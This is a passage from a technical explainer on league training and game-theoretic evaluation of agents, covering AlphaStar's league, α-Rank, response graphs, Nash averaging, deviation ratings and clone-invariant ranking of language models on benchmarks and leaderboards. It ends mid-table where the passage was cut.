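The missing frozen players and exploiters had been central to AlphaStar itself. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes the system as the first AI to reach the top league of a major esport under unrestricted rules. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league of twelve learners that produced almost 900 players over 44 days, most of them frozen copies of the learners at earlier stages.

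| Role | Learners | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions when the current ones are too strong | To find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

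In graph terms, the league is a directed graph that keeps gaining nodes and whose weights adapt. Main exploiters restart from the human-imitating agent each time a copy of them joins the league, and league exploiters do so a quarter of the time. The restarts let them find new tricks instead of becoming all-round players.

Prioritised fictitious self-play sets the weights on past players. If the learner beats an opponent with probability x, the default rule weights that opponent by (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. An alternative rule uses x(1 − x), which favours even matches. Suppose a learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 1, the default rule gives them 7%, 36% and 57% of the games, and the alternative gives them 18%, 50% and 32%. Plain fictitious play would give each a third. Favouring hard opponents pushes the agent to improve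 its worst result instead of its average, so it cannot ignore a rare but strong counter-strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setup, with the same race and map as the later interaction-graph experiment. Main agents that trained only by self-play reached an Elo rating of 1519, but their lowest win rate against any past version of themselves averaged 46%, so they were forgetting how to beat old opponents. Agents that trained against past players raised that win rate to about 70%, but their Elo ratings were much lower, at 1143 with equal weights and 1273 with prioritised weights. An even mix of self-play and prioritised games reached 1540 and 71%.

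Adding exploiters brought larger gains:

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Some of this gain may come from extra computation, since each new role adds learners. The opponents used for the ratings also included 20 league exploiters from the full league, which favours agents that trained against players of that kind.

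The exploiters also account for most of the variety in the league. Counting only wins of at least 70%, Vinyals and colleagues found around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and around 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents mostly beat older ones. An evaluator pool of only main agents would therefore look transitive, even though the full league has many cycles.

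### Leagues in 2026

Recent work uses smaller leagues, often with fixed opponents from outside the learner's history. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of opponents are the learner's past versions, with recent ones more likely. The rest come from 20 fixed racers, four of which learned only to drive fast laps alone. The fixed racers expose the learner to behaviour that self-play would not produce. *AlphaExploitem*, the poker study, combines three pools: the highest-rated past agents, hand-made weak players with human-like faults, and a long record of older versions. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains mostly against scripted bots. It uses the x(1 − x) rule for its games against past versions, with a tenth of the weight spread evenly so that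 every opponent can still be chosen.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares whole training methods in a fighting game. Two forms of independent learning seemed to struggle to improve, and the paper suggests that fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training may suit such games better. The comparison does not rank these three, because league training used about 700 million steps and PSRO about 250 million.

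*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) reports a better-controlled result from a badminton simulator. Ding first trained agents almost entirely against recent versions of themselves, and their ratings levelled off at around 3 million steps. Ding then continued training with a broader pool, in which 70% of opponents came from the whole training history, and the agents kept improving until 5 to 6 million steps. This pattern held on average over five independent runs, although single runs varied. The broader pool also doubled the share of simple scripted opponents, from 5% to 10%, so the older versions may not account for all of the improvement.

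Ananda Kumar varied the share of outside opponents in the Exploding Kittens league. A copy of the learner joined the pool every 10,000 games, which would add up to 125 copies by the end of training and crowd out the 30 fixed opponents. One version therefore reserved at least 40% of its opponent choices for the fixed opponents, which in the end supplied nearly 60% of its games. Another version had no such minimum but was otherwise the same.

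| Result of the agents that reached the final 20 | No minimum | 40% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against two language models | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| Win rate against a rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Win rate against random play | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Average rank among the 20 trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

Playing more fixed opponents during training improved agents' results against every outside opponent but worsened them against other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent trained against copies of itself learns to beat strong players that play as it does, while varied fixed opponents prepare it for unfamiliar play. Only the results against the language models properly test that explanation, because the rule-based bot and the random player were both in the training pool. Each column comes from a few saved versions of a single training run, so a second run could give different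 numbers.

Variety among the fixed opponents did not help inside the league. The strongest recipe used opponents from a single learning algorithm, and it produced eight of the top ten agents in the playoff. But it also started from different teachers, so the opponents may not be the reason it did best.

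## How can players be ranked from the graph of who beats whom?

A payoff table can be reduced to a graph of who beats whom, called the response graph or preference graph. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, where both sides have the same strategies, each strategy is a point and an arrow leads from the loser of each pair to the winner. Tied strategies have arrows in both directions. The arrows show who wins, but not by how much.

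Suppose a fourth player joins rock, paper and scissors and forfeits every round. It loses to the other three and ties only with a copy of itself. Three of the graph's six arrows now form the usual ring, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The other three lead from the forfeiter to each member of the ring, and no arrow leads back to the forfeiter.

### Sink components

Following the arrows from any point in this graph leads to the ring in at most one step and never out of it. The ring is a sink component, a set of points in which every member has a path to every other and no arrow leads out.

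The members of a sink component are natural candidates for the strongest players because each of them beats every player outside it. If an outsider beat or tied with a member, an arrow would lead out of the component. A player who beats everyone else forms a sink component alone. Biggar and Shames note that every game has at least one sink component and a computer can find them all in time proportional to the size of the graph. A two-player zero-sum game has exactly one, apart from complications with ties, and it contains the strategies used in the Nash equilibrium.

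For games with more seats, or where the seats have different strategies, each point of the graph is a profile, or one strategy for each seat. An arrow joins two profiles that differ in one player's strategy and points to the one that player prefers. The concert example has four profiles. If the two people go to different concerts, either gains by joining the other, so arrows lead from both mismatched profiles to both matched ones. Each matched profile is a sink component with a single member, which is the same as a Nash equilibrium in which nobody mixes.

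### α-Rank step by step

A sink component separates the players who remain from those who do not, but it gives no scores. Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, turned the graph into a ranking with a model from evolutionary biology. For a symmetric two-player game, it works as follows:

1. Start with a group of m copies of one player, for example 50 copies of rock.
2. Change one copy into a different player, chosen at random. This copy is the mutant.
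3. Repeatedly pick two members of the group at random. The first adopts the strategy of the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αv)), where v is how much more the second strategy earns than the first when the two meet. The number α is the selection intensity, which sets how strongly payoffs influence copying.
4. Continue until the mutant's strategy has either filled the group or died out. The model assumes that mutations are so rare that this always happens before the next one.
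5. Introduce another mutant and repeat. A player's score is the share of time, in the long run, that its strategy fills the group.

Let u be the mutant's advantage over the original strategy. At every stage, the number of mutants is e^(−αu) times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. The mutant's chance of taking over the whole group is therefore

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αu) + e^(−2αu) + … + e^(−(m−1)αu)) = (1 − e^(−αu)) / (1 − e^(−mαu))

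If u is 0, the chance is 1/m, because every member is equally likely to be the one whose strategy spreads. Paper earns +1 against rock and rock earns −1, so u = 2 for a paper mutant among rocks. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the paper mutant has an 18% chance of taking over. A scissors mutant among rocks has u = −2 and about a 1 in 100,000 chance.

The result is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. Here the state is the strategy that fills the group. When α is large, a winning mutant almost always takes over and a losing one almost never does. Each of the three possible mutants appears a third of the time, which gives these chances of moving after one mutation:

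| From | To rock | To paper | To scissors | To forfeiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Forfeiter | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The long-run distribution is the set of shares that another step leaves unchanged. Rock, paper and scissors each get 1/3 and the forfeiter gets 0. Rock's share after one more step, for example, is 2/3 × 1/3 (staying at rock) plus 1/3 × 1/3 (arriving from scissors), which is again 1/3.

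Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to tables from real games. Among seven variants of AlphaGo, the one that combined all three of the program's components got the whole score. For chess, they compared 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, taken during its training. The final snapshot came first with a score of 0.39, but one taken 86% of the way through came fifth, ahead of several later ones. In a simulated football game, six of the ten agents had a positive score, and there were many cycles among the ten.

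### What the selection intensity does

At α = 0, payoffs have no effect and every player gets the same score. As α rises, the forfeiter's score falls towards zero. With 50 copies in the group, the scores are:

| α | Chance that a winning mutant takes over | Chance that a losing mutant takes over | Rock, paper and scissors, each | Forfeiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 3.1% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 11.1% |
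| 0.05 | 9.6% | 0.07% | 33.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 0.001% | 33.3% | 0.002% |

The effect is more complicated when the wins differ in size. Suppose rock wins 1 from scissors, paper wins 0.5 from rock, and scissors wins 0.1 from paper. Omidshafiei and colleagues discuss a biased game with the same equilibrium.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 6.3% | 62.5% | 31.3% |
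| α-Rank, α = 0.1 | 21.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% |
| α-Rank, α = 1 | 19.2% | 66.8% | 14.0% |
| α-Rank, α = 10 | 31.7% | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| α-Rank, α = 100 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At moderate settings, paper scores highest because the only player that beats it does so narrowly and rarely takes over. At very large settings, even a narrow winner always takes over, so the three players tie. Omidshafiei and colleagues regard this tie as the right answer because each player can be displaced by another. The equilibrium instead gives how often to use each throw against an opponent who plays well.

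The paper recommends starting with a small α and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. In this example, the ranking of paper, rock and scissors stays the same from α = 0.1 to α = 10, although the scores change a lot. A tester who stops in that range could therefore publish a ranking that becomes a tie at a larger α.

Too large an α causes a different problem. In the concert game, with 50 copies per group and α = 10, the chance that a mutant breaks up a matched pair is about 10^(−426). Standard computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the chain can never leave the first matched profile it reaches, and the result depends on where it started.

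### More seats and general-sum games

When a game has several seats, α-Rank uses one group per seat. A mutant appears in one group while the others stay fixed, and u is the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the strategy it would replace, both against those fixed opponents. Each state of the chain is a profile, so α-Rank ranks combinations of strategies. In the concert game, at a large setting, α-Rank gives each matched profile a score of about 1/2 and the mismatched ones almost nothing. *OpenSpiel* (2019) describes a software library for research on games that includes both the one-group and several-group versions.

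The method extends to such games because it does not require a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute outside two-player zero-sum games. A game may also have several equilibria, and the tester then has to choose among them. α-Rank gives a single answer at any finite α because every mutant has a nonzero chance of taking over, so the chain can get from any profile to any other.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested this on Kuhn poker, a small poker game with one card per player. Each seat had four strategies, taken from successive rounds of fictitious play, so the three-player version had 64 profiles and the four-player version had 256. In both versions, the profile in which everyone used the last round's strategy ranked among the top five. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses the same takeover formula for games played over many steps.

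α-Rank's running time rises quickly with the number of seats. The original paper calls the method tractable because its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *α^α-Rank*, object that the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of seats, since N seats with k strategies each produce k^N profiles. They compare the claim to calling the travelling salesman problem easy because finding the shortest route takes little time once someone has listed every route.

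They also estimate that just building the chain for 20 seats with eight strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars. This seems far too high, because their own operation count and hardware price give about $72,000. But the objection still holds, because the game has 8^20, or about 10^18, profiles, and a tester would need a payoff estimate for each one.

An alternative method improves an estimate of the long-run distribution using one randomly chosen profile at a time, so it never stores the full table of moves. It can also start with a few strategies per seat and add best responses. In a driving simulation with five cars and five driving styles per car, it correctly ranked the profile with five sensible drivers first. It handled a problem with about 33 million profiles, although its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of seats.

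None of this is a problem for a symmetric two-player table, where the one-group version has only one state per player, so the 888 agents of the AlphaStar league need 888 states.

### What the ranking hides

A large α discards margins of victory, so winning 51% of games against an opponent produces the same arrow as winning 100%. Small errors in measured win rates can then reverse arrows between closely matched players, and the tester must run enough games to determine each arrow's direction. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* analyses this problem for finite and infinite α.

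Reversing one arrow can change the scores considerably. Suppose the forfeiter beats scissors. The graph now has an arrow from scissors to the forfeiter, so all four players belong to the sink component. At a large α, paper scores 40%, rock 30%, scissors 20% and the forfeiter 10%. The forfeiter gets this 10% even though rock does at least as well as it against every player, and better against rock and the forfeiter. The equilibrium is still a mixture of only rock, paper and scissors, because the forfeiter would lose an average of 1/3 per round against that mixture. Biggar and Shames give a two-player example in which a sink component contains a strategy that is strictly worse than another in every situation.

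A second problem is that players outside the sink component all score close to zero. If one player beats everyone, that player gets the whole score at a large α, and the scores barely distinguish the rest. In the Game Arena poker tournament, GPT-5.2 had a winning record against all nine other models. α-Rank applied to the match results would give it a score of 1 and the others 0, even though some of them beat most of their opponents.

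Adding a copy of a player also shifts the scores. If a second rock joins rock, paper and scissors, each rock gets 20%, paper gets 40% and scissors gets 20%. Scissors' score falls because two of its three possible mutants now beat it, so they displace it twice as often.

### How far does the graph determine long-run play?

The graph describes players who switch one at a time between fixed strategies, but players who learn usually change their mixtures gradually, and several change at once. A standard model of this is the replicator dynamic, in which each strategy's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors with a forfeiter, let f be the forfeiter's share. The forfeiter's average payoff is −(1 − f) and the average over everyone is 0, so f changes at the rate −f(1 − f) and dies out. Only rock, paper and scissors remain, which agrees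 with the graph.

An attractor is a minimal set of mixtures such that play starting nearby always approaches the set and stays close to it. Biggar and Shames report that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains a sink component. A two-player zero-sum game has one attractor, which consists of exactly the mixtures that use only profiles from the sink component.

The graph can also predict play better than the Nash equilibrium does. Biggar and Shames discuss a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, which amounts to rock-paper-scissors with 2 points for a win, 1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The only equilibrium is still the even mixture, which produces a tie a third of the time. But in a tie both players want to switch, while in any other profile only the loser does. The six profiles without a tie therefore form a ring that nobody has a reason to leave:

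| Profile (first player, second player) | Who switches | Next profile |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, scissors | Second | Rock, paper |
| Rock, paper | First | Scissors, paper |
| Scissors, paper | Second | Scissors, rock |
| Scissors, rock | First | Paper, rock |
| Paper, rock | Second | Paper, scissors |
| Paper, scissors | First | Rock, scissors |

Learners that start near this ring approach it and keep cycling around it. Their combined payoff is 3 points in each profile on the ring, compared with an average of 2 at the equilibrium.

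Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) proved in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that sink components and attractors do not always match one to one, although these results had suggested they might. The two concert-goers show why. If they start at different concerts, each gains by switching alone, but if both switch they miss each other again. Suppose a larger game contains this situation, and its other arrows lead from the matched profiles back to the first mismatch. The sink component can then include the first mismatch and both matches but leave out the second mismatch, because no arrow leads there. Players who gradually change their mixtures simultaneously will still sometimes play the second mismatch.

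Biggar and Papadimitriou call a starting point of this kind a local source. A sink component that contains one is never an attractor by itself, because the attractor must also include mixtures outside the component. They also combined several copies of a small game of this type into a two-player game with two sink components but only one attractor. Ranking those two components as separate outcomes would misrepresent how the replicator dynamic behaves.

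*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) extends the question to a broad family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamic. Under these rules, each player adds up what every strategy would have earned so far and favours those with the highest totals, while a penalty discourages putting all the weight on one strategy.

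They prove that if a set of mixtures is stable under any of these rules, no player can strictly gain by switching from a profile inside the set to one outside. The graph can therefore show that a set is not stable. The converse fails in general, but it holds when the set consists of all combinations of some strategies for each seat, as a single matched profile does.

Their counterexample has three players with two strategies each. Seven of the eight profiles form a set that no arrow leaves. However, when the first two players mix evenly in one part of this set, the third player gains on average by switching. Play then starts to include the eighth profile before the other two players adjust, and drifts away from the set. The paper also shows four games with the same graph that differ in only one payoff, but their long-run play ends up in different places.

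Abbadi and colleagues offer a test that uses payoffs as well as arrows. For each pair of profiles, one inside the set and one outside, they add up what each player would gain by switching alone from the inside profile to their strategy in the outside one. If the total is not positive for any pair, and no arrow leaves the set, the set is an attractor of the replicator dynamic.

Shapley's ring passes. From rock against paper, the possible outside profiles are the three ties:

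| Outside profile | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rock | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both paper | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The same calculation works for the other five profiles by symmetry. Any set that passes the test is stable, but some stable sets fail it.

For a two-player zero-sum table, the graph reliably shows which players survive in the long run, at least under the replicator dynamic. Biggar and Shames point out that how much weight each survivor gets depends on the probability assigned to each arrow, and that there is no agreed way to assign these probabilities. α-Rank is one option, and another is to make each probability proportional to the player's gain from switching. For general-sum games or games with more than two seats, even the list of survivors is only an approximation.

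### Using the graph to compare games

Response graphs can also be used to compare games whose tables differ in size. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* summarises each game's graph with a set of measurements, then reduces them to two coordinates so each game can be plotted as a point on a map. The measurements include the number of three-player cycles, the number of arrows into and out of each node, and the entropy of the α-Rank scores, which is high when many players share the score and zero when one player has it all.

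The small examples in this section show how two of these measurements work. They use a large α and divide each measurement by its highest possible value for a graph of the same size.

| Game | Entropy of the scores | Three-player cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With a forfeiter | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| With a forfeiter that beats scissors | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Four players in a strict order | 0 | 0 |

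On the map, versions of Colonel Blotto lie close together, although their tables range from about 20 to 1,000 strategies. Hex, Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four lie near their variants in which each side tries to lose. The AlphaStar league is near games that have a clear order of strength and far from rock-paper-scissors. The researchers take this as evidence that the method works, since the groupings match what people know about the games.

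The measurements also indicate how hard a game is to solve. The researchers ran double oracle on many games and counted the rounds it needed to reach an equilibrium. Games with higher entropy or more three-player cycles tended to need more rounds relative to their size. The average number of arrows into each point was a weaker predictor.

A related technique simplifies a single graph by grouping strategies that have similar connections. In rock-paper-scissors with a second rock, it groups the two rocks and recovers the original ring. In the AlphaStar league, it separates the weak early agents, a group made up mostly of specialised exploiters, and the stronger main agents and league exploiters from one another. Among the soccer agents, it finds several near-duplicate pairs, and the paper suggests merging these during training to save computation.

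The map depends on which players are in each table. The seven AlphaGo variants form an order with no cycles, but a table of sampled players for Go on a 3×3 board has a strongly cyclic graph. As with the AlphaStar league, the AlphaGo table describes its programs better than it describes Go.

To represent a game more fairly, the researchers sampled search programs with different depths and random seeds, and added programs that try to lose. They still call their sampling a heuristic, because a complete table is infeasible for all but the smallest games. Even Tic-Tac-Toe has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently.

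## Which ratings are unaffected by duplicate opponents?

A payoff table can contain several copies of one player, such as saved versions of the same agent or closely related releases of one language model. For example, a pool might contain three rocks, one paper and one scissors, with each throw rated by its average result against all five members.

| | Total against the three rocks | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
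|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +3 | 0 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Scissors | −3 | +1 | 0 | −0.4 |

In a pool with one each of rock, paper and scissors, all three average 0. Adding a copy of rock raises paper's average and lowers that of scissors, although every pairing still has the same result. A rating is clone-invariant if adding a copy of a player leaves every rating unchanged, so plain averages are not clone-invariant.

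Duplicate opponents also change Elo ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Elo fitted to these three players gives A a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B in the pool, that falls to about 63%, because the ratings of A and C now depend mostly on their close games against B.

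Copies are common in practice. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can easily crowd a leaderboard with several checkpoints or minor variants of a language model.

### Nash averaging

In the 2018 paper that introduced multidimensional Elo, Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a rating that adjusts for copies, which they named Nash averaging. It has three steps:

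1. Convert each win rate into log-odds, so that 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 4.6.
2. Treat the resulting table as a zero-sum game and find its Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads probability most evenly, known as the maximum-entropy equilibrium.
3. Rate each player by its average result against that equilibrium.

In the pool with three rocks, every equilibrium gives the rocks a total probability of 1/3, and the most even one gives each rock 1/9. The payoffs here are +1, 0 and −1 rather than log-odds, because a certain win has infinite log-odds. Paper gains 3 × 1/9 from the rocks and loses 1/3 to scissors, so its rating is 0. Rock and scissors are also rated 0, as they were without the copies.

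Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that copies leave Nash averages unchanged. This holds when the table without copies has a single equilibrium, but it can fail when the best players tie. Suppose A and B always tie, while C loses to A by 0.1 on average and to B by 0.5. Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. The most even one gives each a half, so C's rating is −0.3. If a copy of A joins, the most even equilibrium gives A, its copy and B a third each, and C's rating rises to −0.23.

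### Objections to Nash averaging

Every player in the equilibrium gets the same rating, so Nash averaging often reports a tie for first place. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games by setting up a game in which one side picks agents and the other picks the video games hardest for them. A human player was among those tied at the top, although the best programs had seemed better than humans when judged by average score. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the set of video games favoured the programs of the time.

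Lanctot, Larson and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight Atari agents and found that the equilibrium used only four of the 54 games, so the other 50 had no influence on the ratings. They found a similar concentration on AgentBench, a test of 25 language models on eight tasks. GPT-4 came first on seven of the tasks, but the equilibrium put 86.5% of its weight on online shopping, the only task GPT-4 did not win. This left GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

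The ratings can also change a lot when one different player joins. When Lanctot, Larson and colleagues added a human and a random player to the eight Atari agents, the equilibrium switched to a different set of four games, which shared only Breakout with the previous set. The human replaced one of the four agents that had tied for first. In RPS-X, rock, paper and scissors all have a rating of 0 until a fourth strategy that beats all three joins. The equilibrium then consists of that strategy alone, and the other three fall to −2/5.

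Even without a new player, a tiny change in one result can move a rating a long way. Suppose rock beats scissors by 1, scissors beats paper by 1, and paper beats rock by only 0.1. The equilibrium is 48% rock, 48% paper and 5% scissors, and all three have a rating of 0. If rock instead beats paper by 0.1, rock beats both other players and the equilibrium becomes 100% rock. Scissors' rating drops from 0 to −1, although none of its own results changed. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps. They prove only that the old equilibrium is still almost unbeatable after a small change in the table.

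Nash averaging is also limited to two-player zero-sum games, because different equilibria of other games can give different ratings.

### Ratings from correlated equilibria

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any number of seats by using correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of strategies at random and privately tells each player which one to use, and no player gains by disobeying. In the concert game, a coin toss can send both people to Bach or both to Stravinsky. A person told "Bach" would earn nothing by going to Stravinsky alone. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, because players must decide whether to follow the device before they hear its recommendation.

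The payoff rating of a strategy is its average payoff when the device recommends it. For the person who prefers Bach, the coin toss gives Bach a rating of 3 and Stravinsky a rating of 2. If the two people choose independently, as in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, they miss each other 52% of the time and each concert has an average payoff of only 1.2. A rating based on that equilibrium would therefore not reflect the value of coordination.

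In two-player zero-sum games, payoff ratings from the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium are the same as Nash averages, including the ties. Marris and colleagues treat the ties as an advantage and illustrate them with the 2018/19 English Premier League season. That season, Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester and Leicester beat Chelsea. Manchester City, the only club that beat Liverpool, came out even with each of the three over their two matches. The clubs in this cycle share the top rating, although Leicester and Crystal Palace were in the middle of the league table. A supporter who wants to know which club is best over a season would find this odd. The ratings make more sense as a guide to which clubs would matter to someone who could pick any club to face a given opponent.

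A strategy that the equilibrium never uses has no payoff rating. Marris and colleagues deal with this by relaxing the equilibrium slightly, so that every combination of strategies gets some probability. Copies are harder to deal with. A strategy and its copy get equal ratings, but adding the copy may change the other ratings, because the most even equilibrium then spreads its probability differently.

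### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, solved this problem by not choosing an equilibrium at all. They rate a strategy by its deviation gain, which is how much a player would gain on average by ignoring the device and always using that strategy:

r(a′) = sum over all combinations a of σ(a) × [G(a′, others in a) − G(a)]

Here σ(a) is the probability of combination a, and G is the player's payoff. In a coarse correlated equilibrium no gain is above zero, so the ratings are zero or negative. The method finds them with a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers can solve quickly:

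1. Find the probabilities σ that make the largest deviation gain of any strategy as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that prevent it from going lower.
3. Make the largest gain among the remaining strategies as small as possible, without changing the fixed ratings, and repeat until every strategy has a rating.

Each round fixes at least one rating, so there are never more rounds than strategies.

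In the concert game, the solution to the first program is a fair coin toss. A person who prefers Bach and always goes to it loses the 2 points they would get on Stravinsky evenings, which are half of all evenings, so Bach's rating is −1. Stravinsky's rating for the other person is −1 for the same reason. The second program gives each person's less preferred concert a rating of −1.5.

Adding a second, identical Bach option for the Bach lover changes the Stravinsky lover's average payoffs. With each of the Bach lover's options counted equally, the average for Bach rises from 1 to 1.33 and the average for Stravinsky falls from 1.5 to 1, so Bach now ranks above Stravinsky. The deviation ratings remain −1 for Stravinsky and −1.5 for Bach.

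Each strategy adds one constraint to the linear program, which limits the gain from switching to that strategy. A copy has the same payoffs as the original, so its constraint is the same and has no effect. The copy also adds new combinations to the game, but moving probability from the original to the copy changes no one's gain. The possible sets of gains therefore stay the same, and so do the solutions. Adding a strategy that mixes existing ones doesn't change the solutions either, because its constraint is a weighted average of theirs.

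Several choices of σ may solve the programs, but they all give the same ratings. This fixes the problem with Nash averaging when top players tie. In the example with A, B and C, the method chooses the equilibrium where switching to C lowers the payoff most, which is to play B every time. C's rating is −0.5 with or without a copy of A.

### Four models tied on LiveBench

Marris and colleagues (2025) tested the method on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores language models on 18 tasks. They set up a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player earns its model's score on that task minus the other model's score. The task player earns the size of the difference, so it favours tasks that separate the models.

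On results from August 2024, four models shared the top deviation rating: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Elo ratings and plain averages gave almost identical results and did not produce this tie. The four tied because each was strong on a different task, such as a coding task for Claude, summarising for Gemini and the word puzzle Connections for GPT-4o. Marris and colleagues argue that when no model is best at everything, ranking the top ones requires a further assumption about which skills matter.

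This reading is reasonable, but the test cannot confirm it. Marris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general way to score a rating method, so they rely on proofs of its properties. The ratings also depend heavily on the few tasks that separate the best models. If one of those tasks separates them partly by luck, that luck will affect the ratings more than it would affect an average over 18 tasks.

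Simulations also tested whether the ratings are a good guide for improving a population. Each one started with eight random players per seat. In every round, the program rated the players and replaced the lowest quarter with new random ones. The measure of success was the population's distance from an equilibrium of the full game. In a zero-sum game, both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a general-sum game, only deviation ratings did. Average payoffs changed in about the same way under both methods, so deviation ratings had an advantage only in stability. The simulations covered only two games, so the result is suggestive at most.

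### Prompts as players

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, lets users submit prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers, then ranks the models by Elo ratings. Both its prompts and its models can include near-copies. If many users send similar prompts, the models that answer them well move up the ranking.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of evaluation as a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model.

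| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| King | From −1 to +1, depending on how much a judge prefers the king's answer to the rebel's |
| Rebel | The opposite of the king's payoff, but −1 if both choose the same model |
| Prompt player | The size of the king's payoff, whichever side wins |

The penalty for matching the king's model stops both sides from always choosing the same model. As with deviation ratings, a model's rating is how much the king gains on average by switching to it in equilibrium.

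The researchers took 500 prompts from a set called arena-hard and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge each pair of answers from 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came first in their equilibrium ratings. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. Its Elo ranking had fallen far by 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500 copies, which doubled the number of prompts.

The experiment's main weakness is that the judge was also one of the models being rated. Liu, Gemp and colleagues warn that it may prefer its own answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of which model was best. It is better evidence of how copies affect ratings, because both kinds of rating used the same judgments.

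Their method chooses an equilibrium, so it needs a measure of evenness that ignores copies. Suppose a player has two strategies, A and B, and two copies of B join. Under ordinary entropy, the most even mixture gives each of the four strategies 1/4, so B's total is 3/4. Affinity entropy compares the strategies' payoffs and treats identical strategies as a group, so A and the group of Bs get 1/2 each. With ordinary entropy, the rankings were no longer immune to the added prompts. Near-duplicate prompts fall outside the guarantee, but adding them changed the rankings gradually.

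Liu, Gemp and colleagues also simulated how the choice of rating might affect model development. Each simulated model had a level in several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of those skills. In every round they added the new model that would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models became increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common among the initial prompts. Adding the prompts that best separated the models made this worse. Under equilibrium ratings, the focus moved from skill to skill and the models stayed well-rounded. The simulated developers cared only about their rating, so the result shows the incentive a rating creates, not how real developers behave.

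### Tasks as voters

Nash averaging and its successors need scores that are comparable across tasks. On the raw Atari scores, for example, Nash averaging would put all its weight on one skiing game, because every agent scores below −10,000 there. Voting-as-Evaluation, proposed by Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, avoids this by treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents and combining the rankings with an established voting rule.

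Suppose five tasks rank three agents. Two tasks rank them A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C ranks above A on three of the five tasks and above B on the same three, so it is a Condorcet winner, meaning an agent that beats every other agent head-to-head. If each pairwise comparison on a task counts as a game, A wins seven of its ten games and C wins six, so Elo puts A first. A leads because it beats B on all five tasks, while C beats B on only three. Without B, C would lead A by three wins to two, and each copy of B adds two more wins to A's total than to C's.

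Voting rules differ in how they handle these cases. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues compare them on three properties:

| Voting rule | Ranks a Condorcet winner first | Unaffected by copies of an agent | If two groups of voters choose the same winner, so do the groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, Borda, plurality | No | No | Yes |
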